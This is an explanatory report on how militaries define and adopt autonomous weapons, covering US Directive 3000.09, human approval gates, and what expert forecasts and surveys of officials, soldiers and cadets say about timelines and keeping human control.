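# How militaries adopt autonomous weapons and keep human control: the evidence from expert surveys and wargames

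## What is an autonomous weapon, and at which points can a human approve or stop an attack?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have had such weapons for more than forty years, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could. More kinds of weapons might now work this way. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio links between drones and their pilots, and some drones can now carry on without the link by using software that recognises vehicles in a camera image. Armed forces have to decide how many such weapons they want and which decisions humans should still make for each.

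They seldom publish those decisions. The US Department of Defense has had a written policy since 2012 but has disclosed little about how it applies the policy or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Researchers therefore ask experts and officers what they expect and want, run experiments on them, and watch them play wargames. Understanding this research requires defining some terms, because two people who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers about "autonomous weapons" if they define the phrase differently.

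### Who picks the target

The definition above comes almost word for word from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. If an operator has selected the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even when it tracks potential targets, times the shot and steers to the target by itself. The operator may also select a "specific target group", meaning a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group.

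Missile defences are the oldest case. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but switches it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive in 2023. Israel's Iron Dome also has a fully autonomous defensive mode, according to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Under the Directive's test, both systems are autonomous weapons when operating in these modes. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, instead treats missile defence as human-machine teaming.

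A loitering munition circles over an area until it dives on a target, and it can be semi-autonomous or autonomous. The US Army's Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance programme supplies such munitions to infantry units. In most concepts for their use, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a human still selects the target and confirms the attack, which makes them semi-autonomous. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described a munition that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs an image classifier until something matches a Russian tank. That munition is autonomous because a human chose only the type of target, not the particular tank.

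The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be narrow. An older US Army design was for a missile that would carry six anti-armour submunitions up to 190 miles, each of which would then search for its own vehicle. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, places it among weapons meant for a concentrated group of targets that an operator has already chosen. Under the Directive's wording, that makes it semi-autonomous, although its submunitions search in much the same way as an autonomous weapon.

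Drones with terminal guidance are closest to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian attack drones can finish an attack on their own if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. If the pilot had already chosen the target, the drone is only homing in on it, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If the drone could instead pick another target from a stored library of permitted targets, it would be an autonomous weapon, though someone watching the explosion could not tell the two cases apart.

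Other writers use a much stricter definition. Another contributor to War on the Rocks reserves "true AI autonomy" for systems that carry out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data, which rules out a drone that a pilot flew for all but the last kilometre. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that no one has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though it later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Horowitz, who uses the Directive's definition, says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. A forecaster asked when militaries will first field such weapons could therefore defend either "the early 1980s" or "not yet", depending on the definition.

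### One attack, gate by gate

An approval gate is a step where the process stops until an authorised person agrees. Suppose a brigade wants to send loitering munitions against tanks behind the enemy's front.

The review stage comes long before any battle. Lawyers check whether forces can use the weapon lawfully, testers check that it works against an enemy trying to fool it, and senior officials must also approve some weapons. At this stage, nobody knows which specific targets the weapon will hit or in which war.

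At the mission gate, a commander authorises a specific operation with specific munitions and sets its limits. Deveraux proposes a checklist for the commander's staff that would cover flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may run without human contact. Under this proposal, a division or joint task force would authorise munitions that go deep into enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion would authorise less controversial ones. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* describes a scheme in which commanders divide the battlefield into cells and give each a maximum level of autonomy that expires after a set time. A weapon might temporarily have full authority in an empty cell and much less in one with a hospital.

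The target gate is the point where a person chooses a specific target to attack, such as a vehicle. The person may have found the target on a screen, or may be accepting a suggestion from a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. Formally, the gate is the same in both cases.

The release gate is the go-ahead to attack the chosen target. In a typical drone strike in Ukraine, on either side, a commander gives it. The whole team for one drone is three to six people, according to CSIS. Commanders can also give the go-ahead in advance for a category of targets. Air defence crews work under "weapons hold" (fire only in self-defence or on a specific order), "weapons tight" (fire only at targets positively identified as hostile) or "weapons free" (fire at anything not positively identified as friendly). The American Mind's *Machines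 Under Command* argues that this scale would extend naturally to autonomous weapons.

An ordinary missile's launch and release happen at the same moment. A loitering munition may be launched before anyone has found a target, so its launch passes only the mission gate. If it then selects a tank to attack on its own, no human approves the attack at the target or release gate, and the launch was the last human decision.

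The remaining way for a human to stop an attack is to abort it. Unlike an approval, this is a veto, so the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, and an overloaded operator can let it through by doing nothing. Aborting also requires a working communications link. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where communications are down, that nobody can overrule after launch. Radar-homing missiles from the 1980s have the same limitation.

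### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms describe whether a military has a person approve or supervise attacks. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop supervises the attack and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack.

| Gate | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before fielding | Kept | Kept | Kept |
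| Mission authorisation | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Choice of target | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Release against that target | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Chance to abort | Depends on the weapon | Kept | Dropped |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three terms to the Directive's categories: semi-autonomous weapons are "in the loop", operator-supervised ones are "on the loop", and autonomous ones are "out of the loop". These terms do not always show whether a human can stop an attack. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" because a human chose its target, but nobody can call it back after launch. The crew of an operator-supervised missile defence is only "on the loop" but can break off an attack, because the Directive defines the category by that ability.

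Some specialists dislike the terms because of the top two rows. People review and dispatch even the most independent weapon, so for Deveraux a human is always in the loop, and the only question is where one starts drawing the loop. Horowitz would abandon the phrases because they suggest continuous supervision, which ordinary guided weapons never had. The terms also make survey answers ambiguous, because an officer who insists on a human in the loop may mean the release gate or only the mission gate.

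### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human to approve every shot. It also does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", an omission Horowitz says was intentional. On that reading, a commander who orders autonomous aircraft to hunt enemy bombers on a given mission has already exercised the required judgment in giving that order.

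The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible and allows the right level of human judgment to differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Deveraux found the word nearly two dozen times in a short document and objects that it gives commanders no actual requirements to meet before they launch. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the whole Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Horowitz answered, in the interview with Schneider, that the law of war and separate Pentagon rules on the use of force, rather than the Directive, govern whether a human takes a real part in the decision.

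Other governments use different terms for the human role. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that many existing guided weapons would not meet that standard.

The Directive requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. In the first review, they verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, and that the weapon will stop or ask an operator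 for input if it cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. In the second, they require evidence from testing, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

Many weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. (The Congressional Research Service says the review covers some semi-autonomous systems, which seems to conflict with the Directive's text.) Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by firing at objects rather than people. The Phalanx is exempt for this reason. The tank-hunting munition would have to go through both rounds of review, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived them for urgent military need. The Directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or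 systems that are not weapons. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because it argues that the lethal decision is increasingly made there. These rules come from the 2023 text, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days.

### Developing, buying, fielding and using

A report that some military "has" autonomous weapons may refer to any of four stages, and years can separate them.

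Development comes first, and much of it happens before any senior official reviews the weapon. Under the Directive, formal development starts only after early prototyping, so engineers can build and test an autonomous weapon without the special approval. Buying the weapon involves contracts and budgets. Fielding, under the Directive, means making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes trials and exercises. Using it autonomously is a further decision, which a commander or operator may make one day and not the next.

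A military may develop a weapon without fielding it, or field it without routinely using it autonomously. The Army developed its tank-seeking submunition, but CNAS notes that the missile meant to carry it was never fielded. The Navy fielded the Phalanx in 1980, and its crews still normally keep it under direct control. The Army's new loitering munitions can track moving targets with their own sensors, but most plans for them keep human control over both the choice of target and the release of the weapon. A purchase is therefore weak evidence that a military will use a weapon autonomously, and a forecast that the weapon will be fielded gives little indication of which human controls will remain.

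### The kinds of evidence

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for estimates, often a date or a probability. A typical question might be what year some army will field a loitering munition that picks its own targets. Readers can later check the estimates against what happened.

Opinion surveys usually measure what people want or would accept, which can differ from what they expect to happen. A colonel may want a human to approve the release of a weapon and still fully expect the army to drop that requirement.

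In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a question. Half might read about a strike that the operator can abort, and half about the same strike without that option. Any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the changed detail. The method measures only how people react to a written description.

In a wargame, people play the sides in a simulated conflict and face the consequences of their decisions, which the organisers determine by rules or by their own judgment (adjudication). Researchers can observe how people choose under pressure from an opponent and often a time limit. Someone who says in a questionnaire that they would always require human approval before a weapon is released may drop that requirement when simulated missiles are approaching. The pressure is artificial, though, and a rule that rewards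 fast firing will lead players to delegate firing decisions to machines.

In a table-top exercise, a facilitator leads a group through a scenario, usually with no opposing side and no scored outcome. The record shows how people reason about a choice together and what they think they would do.

In the newest method, language models, which are AI programs trained on large amounts of text, play the wargame in place of people, and researchers record their moves. Researchers can repeat such a game hundreds of times at little cost, but the results are evidence about human officers only to the extent that someone has compared the models' moves with those people make in the same game.

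## How soon have experts expected militaries to field autonomous weapons?

Most published forecasts put the arrival of autonomous weapons between 2030 and 2040, decades after the Phalanx gun entered service. The forecasters presumably had weapons more independent than the Phalanx in mind, such as a drone that searches a wide area for vehicles or people, but the organisers seldom said so in their questions. Only a handful of these forecasts exist, and the respondents range from arms control specialists to members of the public.

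### The 2014 surveys

The oldest of these forecasts appears in CNAS's *#CreativeDisruption Survey 3 Results* (2014), part of a series of surveys about military technology up to 2030. Large majorities of respondents believed that a major power would "develop and deploy a fully autonomous weapons system" by 2030. They were much less confident that minor powers or non-state actors would do so. CNAS concluded that respondents expected military technology to spread beyond the major powers only to a limited extent.

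The gap may have little to do with autonomy. Respondents gave the same pattern of answers about two other events: a directed-energy weapon, such as a laser, being used in combat, and a drone shooting down a crewed warplane. They may have expected major powers to get any expensive weapon first.

In its written summary, CNAS did not give a percentage for the autonomous weapon, say how many people answered, or define "fully autonomous". In CNAS's previous survey, *#CreativeDisruption Survey 2 Results* (2014), published six weeks earlier, 81% expected a drone to shoot down a crewed fighter or bomber by 2030. CNAS later listed that event among those that "large majorities" expected, so the percentage for autonomous weapons could have been similar.

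A yes-or-no question shows how many respondents think an event more likely than not, but not how sure they are, so even 81% would not mean that experts thought a deployment 81% likely. Suppose that 80 of 100 respondents each see a 55% chance of a deployment by 2030, and the other 20 see a 5% chance. Then 80% will say yes, though their estimates average only 45%. The share saying yes can also be lower than the average estimate. If 60 respondents are 99% sure and the other 40 put the chance at 45%, only 60% will say yes, though the average estimate is about 77%.

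In the March survey, just over half of respondents also thought that major militaries would have "fully integrated" autonomous systems within 20 years, by 2034. The term "autonomous systems" includes unarmed machines, such as self-driving supply trucks. Just over half expected unmanned systems, which a person may steer by remote control, to be fully integrated within a decade. These answers are broadly consistent with those about deployment, since a major power could deploy one autonomous weapon long before such systems became a normal part of its forces.

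Some researchers asked what would appear within a fixed period. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) interviewed 24 experts for a US Air Force study of military uses of AI that already existed or would emerge in the next 10 to 15 years. They did the work in 2017 and 2018, so the period ended around 2030. This kind of study can show which technologies experts take seriously, but not when they expect each one to appear.

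### The Hamburg study

The most elaborate forecast, funded by the German foreign ministry, comes from the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) surveyed 30 experts about twelve emerging military technologies in the United States, Russia and China. The experts answered between September and November 2021, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All of them came from Western Europe or North America and had worked on related subjects for at least five years.

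For each technology, the experts scored each country's "technology readiness level" in 2021 and forecast it for 2030 and 2040. The scale has nine steps, which engineers also use for civilian projects:

- Levels 1 to 3 are research, from the observation of a basic principle to an experimental proof that the idea works.
- Levels 4 to 6 are development, first in a laboratory and then in a realistic setting.
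- Levels 7 to 9 are deployment. At level 7 engineers have demonstrated a prototype in operational conditions, at level 8 the system is complete and qualified, and at level 9 it has proved itself in operation.

Each expert who answered in full gave nine scores for a technology, one for each of the three countries in each of the three years. Favaro and colleagues measured how much the experts agreed using the standard deviation, which shows how far scores spread around their average.

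One of the twelve technologies was "AI for weapons and effects". The experts expected it to be deployable, meaning level 7 or higher on this scale, by 2040 in the United States, Russia and China. Favaro and colleagues plotted each country's scores as lines on a chart and described the results in words, so this finding is a range of scores by a given date, not an exact score. The experts expected the other eleven technologies to be deployable by 2040 too, although Favaro and colleagues write "most" in one passage and list all twelve in their main results. The experts thought only half would be deployable by 2030. Favaro and colleagues single out hypersonic and directed-energy weapons for a large jump by then, but do not mention AI weapons there.

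The experts saw the three countries as fairly evenly matched, although they named different obstacles in each:

| Country | Obstacles to AI weapons that experts named |
|---|---|
| United States | Legal and moral objections; dependence on older platforms |
| Russia | Less money; weaker research and development; a less dynamic private sector |
| China | Corruption; state control that could stifle innovation; a less dynamic private sector |

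The main obstacles were technical and common to all three. Good data on targets is hard to collect and interpret, machine-learning software is not reliable enough, real battlefields are complicated, and an enemy can take countermeasures. Several experts doubted that AI weapons would ever perform as well as their advocates hoped. The experts thought militaries would pursue such weapons anyway, because they expected an advantage in speed and feared falling behind their rivals.

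AI weapons forecast to be "deployable by 2040" might not be autonomous or in use by then. The category covers AI that helps to "surveil, capture, disable, and/or strike" targets, including decision support for targeting, so an army could reach level 9 with software that recommends targets to an officer who approves every attack. The scale was also ambiguous. Under the instructions, a score referred to the "adoption and application" of a technology by a country's armed forces, but the nine levels describe how well the technology works. One expert might have given a 9 because an AI weapon would function by 2040, and another because armies would be using it.

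In a separate question, Favaro and colleagues asked experts to rate from zero to five how far each technology could strengthen or weaken "meaningful human control over targeting decisions". In their written comments on AI weapons, the experts worried about losing that control. The question did not ask for a date, so the study gives a date for the technology but not for the removal of the target gate or the release gate.

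The 2040 date is also somewhat suspect because the researchers chose it as the last year on the form. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay close to a number they have been shown, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Favaro and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the experts expected all twelve technologies to mature by 2040.

For almost every technology, the experts disagreed more about its present state than about its future. Their scores on AI for cyber operations did not vary at all for 2030 and 2040. The experts could not have known more about 2040 than about 2021, so this agreement is probably an effect of the scale. Once everyone expects a technology to mature eventually, their scores cluster near the top. Experts who would have given quite different dates for the first real deployment might all have entered a 9 for 2040.

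The sample was also small. The researchers recruited experts through their professional networks and required them to feel able to score only five of the twelve technologies, so fewer than 30 may have scored AI weapons. The researchers did not ask the experts how confident they were. The war that followed changed the outlook, particularly for Russia. Favaro and colleagues, writing in September 2022, thought sanctions might make it harder for Russia to acquire the new technologies. Jamming in the war has also given both armies an urgent reason to use more autonomous drones, which the experts could not have taken into account in 2021.

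### Forecasts since 2024

In *Future Dynamics of Warfare*, five officers studying at the US Army War College called it "almost certain", meaning a chance of 86% to 99%, that nations would use lethal autonomous weapons in combat by 2035 (Bell, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). They also thought it "likely", meaning 56% to 70%, that drone swarms would disrupt enemy forces more effectively by the same year. They wrote the report for an intelligence official at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, who had asked how innovations in current wars would shape warfare by 2035.

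Each of these figures was one officer's judgement, though they look like the output of a panel. Miller, a logistics officer, made the estimate on autonomous weapons. He listed as weaknesses that he had worked alone, without a structured method, and had no special expertise in political science. Bell, an aviator, made the estimate on swarms and reported limited experience of the subject. His estimate is also hard to check, because he did not say how to measure whether swarms disrupt an enemy "more effectively".

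Miller argued that the great powers would not accept a binding treaty against autonomous weapons, and that a country fighting for survival would hand more decisions to machines as the war went on. He used a ten-level scale of automation, on which the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves at level 5, gives the human a limited time to veto it at level 6, and decides everything and ignores the human at level 10. Miller thought that a nation facing an existential threat was 71% to 85% likely to move quickly to the top two levels. On this account, a military could buy a weapon that requires human approval and remove that requirement in wartime without buying anything new.

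Dated forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The most direct comes from Metaculus (2025), a website where members of the public forecast events. The question was when any member of the G-20 would field lethal AI weapons that are fully autonomous, with no human in the loop, and 17 people had answered it. They spread their probability over possible dates, and the site combined the results:

- a 25% chance by late April 2029
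- a 50% chance by May 2031
- a 75% chance by July 2037
- a 7.4% chance that it happens only after January 2050, or never.

An October 2025 version, also with 17 forecasters, had a midpoint of April 2031, so the estimate was fairly stable. It was also very uncertain, since the middle half of the probability covered about eight years. With so few forecasters, one or two new ones could move it noticeably.

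These answers can be compared with CNAS's from 2014 because both concern roughly the year 2030. In 2014, large majorities of respondents expected a major power to deploy a fully autonomous weapon by then. The Metaculus forecasters put the chance that any G-20 member would field one at somewhat below 50%, even though the G-20 includes several smaller powers as well as the United States, China and Russia. The two groups may have disagreed less than it seems, because someone who thought the chance was only 55% could have answered "yes" in 2014. The Metaculus forecasters may also have taken "fielded with no human in the loop" as a stricter test than "deployed".

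*Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, posted on Metaculus by another user, Wombat, covers the period up to 2035. The word "slaughterbots" comes from a campaign film about tiny drones that use facial recognition to hunt people. The combined estimate was 68% when 53 people had answered, and had risen to 80% by October 2025, when 59 had. At that time, the site's estimate of the chance that a G-20 country would field autonomous weapons by 2035 was below 75%. So the site's forecasters thought a mass killing outside war was more likely than official fielding by a large state. CNAS's respondents had expected the opposite order, with major powers well ahead of non-state actors.

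The two Metaculus estimates do not strictly conflict, because a criminal group could build such drones without any army fielding them, and different people answered each question. Still, 80% is remarkably high for an event of that kind, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

Larger forecasting projects have mostly covered other topics. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the ninth round of a long-running expert panel, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic decline and government restrictions on AI models. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. Its section on timelines covers "AGI-like" and "ASI-like" systems, meaning AI that roughly matches or far exceeds general human abilities. Its questions about warfare cover how militaries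 integrate AI and which uses they should rule out. Forecasts of human-level AI are a poor guide to when militaries will field autonomous weapons, because a munition can pick out a tank with far simpler software.

### How the choice of milestone moves the date

The organisers of these forecasts asked about different events:

| Forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, March 2014 | Major militaries fully integrate autonomous systems | Over 50% of respondents say within 20 years |
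| CNAS, May 2014 | A major power develops and deploys a fully autonomous weapon | "Large majorities" say by 2030 |
| Favaro and colleagues | AI for weapons and effects is deployable | By 2040 in all three countries |
| Bell and colleagues | Nations use lethal autonomous weapons in combat | 86% to 99% likely by 2035 |
| Metaculus | A G-20 country fields lethal weapons with no human in the loop | 50% likely by May 2031 |

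In March 2021 the United Nations reported that someone had used the Kargu-2, an attack drone from a Turkish company, as a lethal autonomous weapon in Libya, apparently for the first time. It remained unclear whether the drone was choosing its own targets or a person was flying it.

The first use of a lethal autonomous weapon in combat may have been in 2020. Miller, in the War College report, mentions an "unsuccessful use" of one in Libya that year. By his own account, then, the event he called almost certain by 2035 had already happened once, unless he meant successful or widespread use. The Libyan case does not show that a G-20 country has fielded such a weapon. The drone was made in Turkey, a G-20 member, but its use in Libya does not show that Turkey's own forces field it in an autonomous mode. Metaculus forecasters, answering several years after the Libyan report, still put the midpoint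 for fielding by a G-20 country at 2031. The choice of milestone can therefore account for the gap of about eleven years between the two dates, even if everyone agrees about the drone.

Technical readiness would give yet another date. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) says that nobody had independently verified this, but that the technology to build such a weapon "certainly exists". By that account, the technology was ready by early 2024, whereas the Hamburg experts had forecast that it would be ready sometime before 2040.

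In wartime, militaries can use autonomous weapons before fielding them, because a unit may try out a few autonomous drones long before its defence ministry formally adopts them. A forecast of first use should therefore often be earlier than a forecast of fielding, and neither gives the date when autonomous attacks become routine.

The Metaculus question also doesn't specify which human controls would remain. The literal meaning of "no human in the loop" includes weapons with a human on the loop, who supervises and can abort. The forecasters were probably thinking of weapons without a supervisor, but their midpoint of 2031 for fielding is not a forecast that humans will lose the ability to abort that year.

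The strictest milestone is a public admission of use. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) covered lethal force against a human target within the following four quarters. The drone had to qualify as an autonomous weapon and operate autonomously during the attack, and an official authorized to speak had to confirm it. Under such a rule, a forecaster who correctly predicted an attack would be scored as wrong if the attack stayed secret. An administrator later voided the question.

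The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* asked whether the United States or China would build a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028, judging by information public as of 2038. Because governments may keep such systems secret, the ten-year wait gives them time to disclose what they did, or others time to find out. It also asked when someone would report that either country had fielded weapons on an unmanned naval vessel. The answer to that question is the date of the report, even if the vessel went to sea years earlier, and a person on shore could still be approving every shot.

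## Which decisions do officials and soldiers say must stay with humans?

In a 2026 survey of US national security practitioners, 96% wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% would rule out autonomous systems using lethal force without human authorisation. Soldiers and trainee officers in other surveys were often uneasy about weapons that attack on their own, but people who want a human "involved" seldom say which step a human should have to approve.

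### The 2026 survey of US practitioners

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents were current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical experts, all based in the United States. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and about half of that group had served in the Department of Defense. More respondents named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise (55%) than defence, command and control, or weapons (35%). The results therefore probably reflect the views of people who write weapons policy more than those of people who fire weapons.

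The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and offered each $150. They acknowledge that this probably overrepresented people who already cared about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and also organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. There is no sign that the funder influenced the answers, but people who think worries about AI risk are overblown may have been less likely to accept the invitation.

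The respondents chose from a list of red lines, meaning uses of AI to rule out, that they would propose "to prevent escalation or large-scale harm":

| Red line | Share who would propose it |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| AI must not autonomously start military actions that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
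| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous operational escalation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Nuclear command systems are the sensors, communications and procedures that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear forces. The 89% objected to AI controlling these systems autonomously. That objection does not cover AI that helps people interpret a radar warning.

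### What the 56% means

The other 44% do not necessarily favour lethal autonomy. Respondents picked the red lines they would propose, and they could have left this one out for many reasons. They might think current policy is good enough, doubt that rivals would respect a ban, or want to keep missile defences that fire automatically. They might also want a human to approve every attack but see little connection between an autonomous strike on one tank and "large-scale harm".

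The 56% figure is also hard to interpret, because "human authorisation" could refer to more than one gate. If a commander's approval of the mission counts, the red line allows loitering munitions sent to hunt tanks, even though no human approves the individual targets. If authorisation means approval at the release gate, the red line would forbid those munitions and the Phalanx gun in its automatic mode. Some of the 56% might therefore accept a weapon that others meant to ban.

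The panel's other answers suggest that few of the 44% want no restrictions. Of the whole panel, 61% said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% opposed this. In written comments on red lines, respondents most often named autonomy in lethal force itself. One respondent wanted a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, which would still allow the tank-hunting munition.

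Still, the panel was willing to fund autonomous weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. Software and cybersecurity got the most, at 22 points on average. Autonomous weapons and the other four combinations each received within two points of an even share, about 17 points. A respondent could, without contradiction, fund such weapons and insist that a human authorise their use, as current US policy allows.

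### Decisions too fast for a human

Panel members also ranked their top three concerns about the military's use of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third, then averaged the scores. The top concern, which 62% of the panel placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations until humans could no longer command and control them. Fully autonomous lethal systems came second, and enemy AI eroding American technological superiority came third.

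The top-ranked risk could undermine the red line on lethal autonomy without anyone breaking it. Suppose a decision-support system suggests a target every few seconds and an officer has to accept or reject each one. The officer still authorises every attack but has no time to check whether the software is right. A rule that requires human authorisation does not prevent this unless it also sets how much time or information the officer must have.

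The 42 respondents who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons raised a similar problem. Among them, 62% put automation bias (relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants) under time pressure in their top three nuclear risks, and the same share chose erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations. In written answers, the outcome they feared most was a nuclear war that nobody intended, started by a false warning or a misreading during a crisis. In that scenario, a human may well make the final decision, as 96% of the whole panel wanted, but base it on bad information from a machine.

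When asked what helps or hinders the US military in adopting AI, respondents mostly wrote about more ordinary things. The researchers sorted these answers into themes with the help of language models, then read all of them to check the result. The main obstacles were:

- too few people in the military and government who understand AI
- data that sits in separate systems which cannot exchange it
- slow procurement, which roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles mentioned
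- a culture that punishes failed programmes and so discourages experiments.

The 2026 panel's themes do not include moral objections to lethal autonomy, whereas the Hamburg experts of 2021 listed legal and moral objections as an obstacle to AI weapons in the United States. The two groups answered different questions, since the 2026 panel was writing about military AI of every kind, including logistics software. But if its members are right about what slows adoption, faster procurement and better data would speed the adoption of autonomous weapons without resolving the disagreement about human authorisation.

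### Soldiers, cadets and staff officers

Few researchers have asked military personnel which decisions must stay with humans. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two US war colleges, but asked what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. The most relevant surveys come from the United States, Australia and Finland.

The US Army's armaments centre wanted soldiers' views on what its engineers should build. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports answers gathered from more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some answered in person after mock battles and others online. The main questionnaire asked 88 respondents for written opinions on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Another asked 140 respondents how far they agreed with statements about armed and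 unarmed battlefield robots.

The soldiers disagreed about lethal autonomous weapons. Some would never use one, some would accept one if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify, target and attack on its own. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report how many soldiers took each position, so it is unclear which was most common. Respondents were generally more comfortable using AI to detect and identify targets than to kill them. They also wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon throughout an attack, and especially to stop it in an emergency.

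In two much smaller questionnaires, soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be in its output before they would act on it. In one, 22 soldiers answered for a human target, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, at successive steps of an attack. The other, a pilot with ten soldiers, compared "weapons tight" with "weapons free" orders. The average answer was 70% to 80%. In their written answers, soldiers had demanded at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance of hitting their own side. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a soldier who gets a 75% confident suggestion can still check the target, whereas an autonomous weapon may act on a mistake before anyone checks. With so few respondents, the averages are only a rough indication.

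Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey questions were sometimes hard to read and did not distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons clearly enough, and that soldiers had to speculate about weapons they had never handled.

The Australian survey is larger and its questions are easier to compare. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. The researchers asked whether they would be willing to deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission, and described robots with four levels of independence:

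- A human operator controls every function. Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
- The robot is under human control but performs some preprogrammed functions by itself. 6% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
- The robot makes preprogrammed decisions about using force within predefined areas. 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing, and many more were unsure than at the level below.
- The robot meets common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. About 47% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.

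The last figure is calculated from the results for each service: 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. Galliott and Wyatt describe those unwilling at this level as a majority, and in their conclusion as a "significant majority", but by their own figures the share was just under half.

The cadets' answers changed most when the robot could decide on its own to use force. Galliott and Wyatt say that their third level corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, but under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a robot that chose its own targets within a permitted area would be autonomous. About half of the cadets may therefore have accepted an autonomous weapon, as long as its area and rules were fixed beforehand. Humans would still decide on the mission, but the robot would choose the targets and decide when to fire.

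When the cadets rated what influenced their answers, 75.5% called loss of human control an important risk, compared with 86% for the accuracy of targeting, 83% for safety and 59.4% for accountability. This suggests that many wanted control mainly because they feared the robot would hit the wrong people. If so, a record of accurate shooting might change their minds, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill. Willingness to deploy is also an indirect measure, since a cadet could be willing to serve beside a robot and still think the army should not have bought it.

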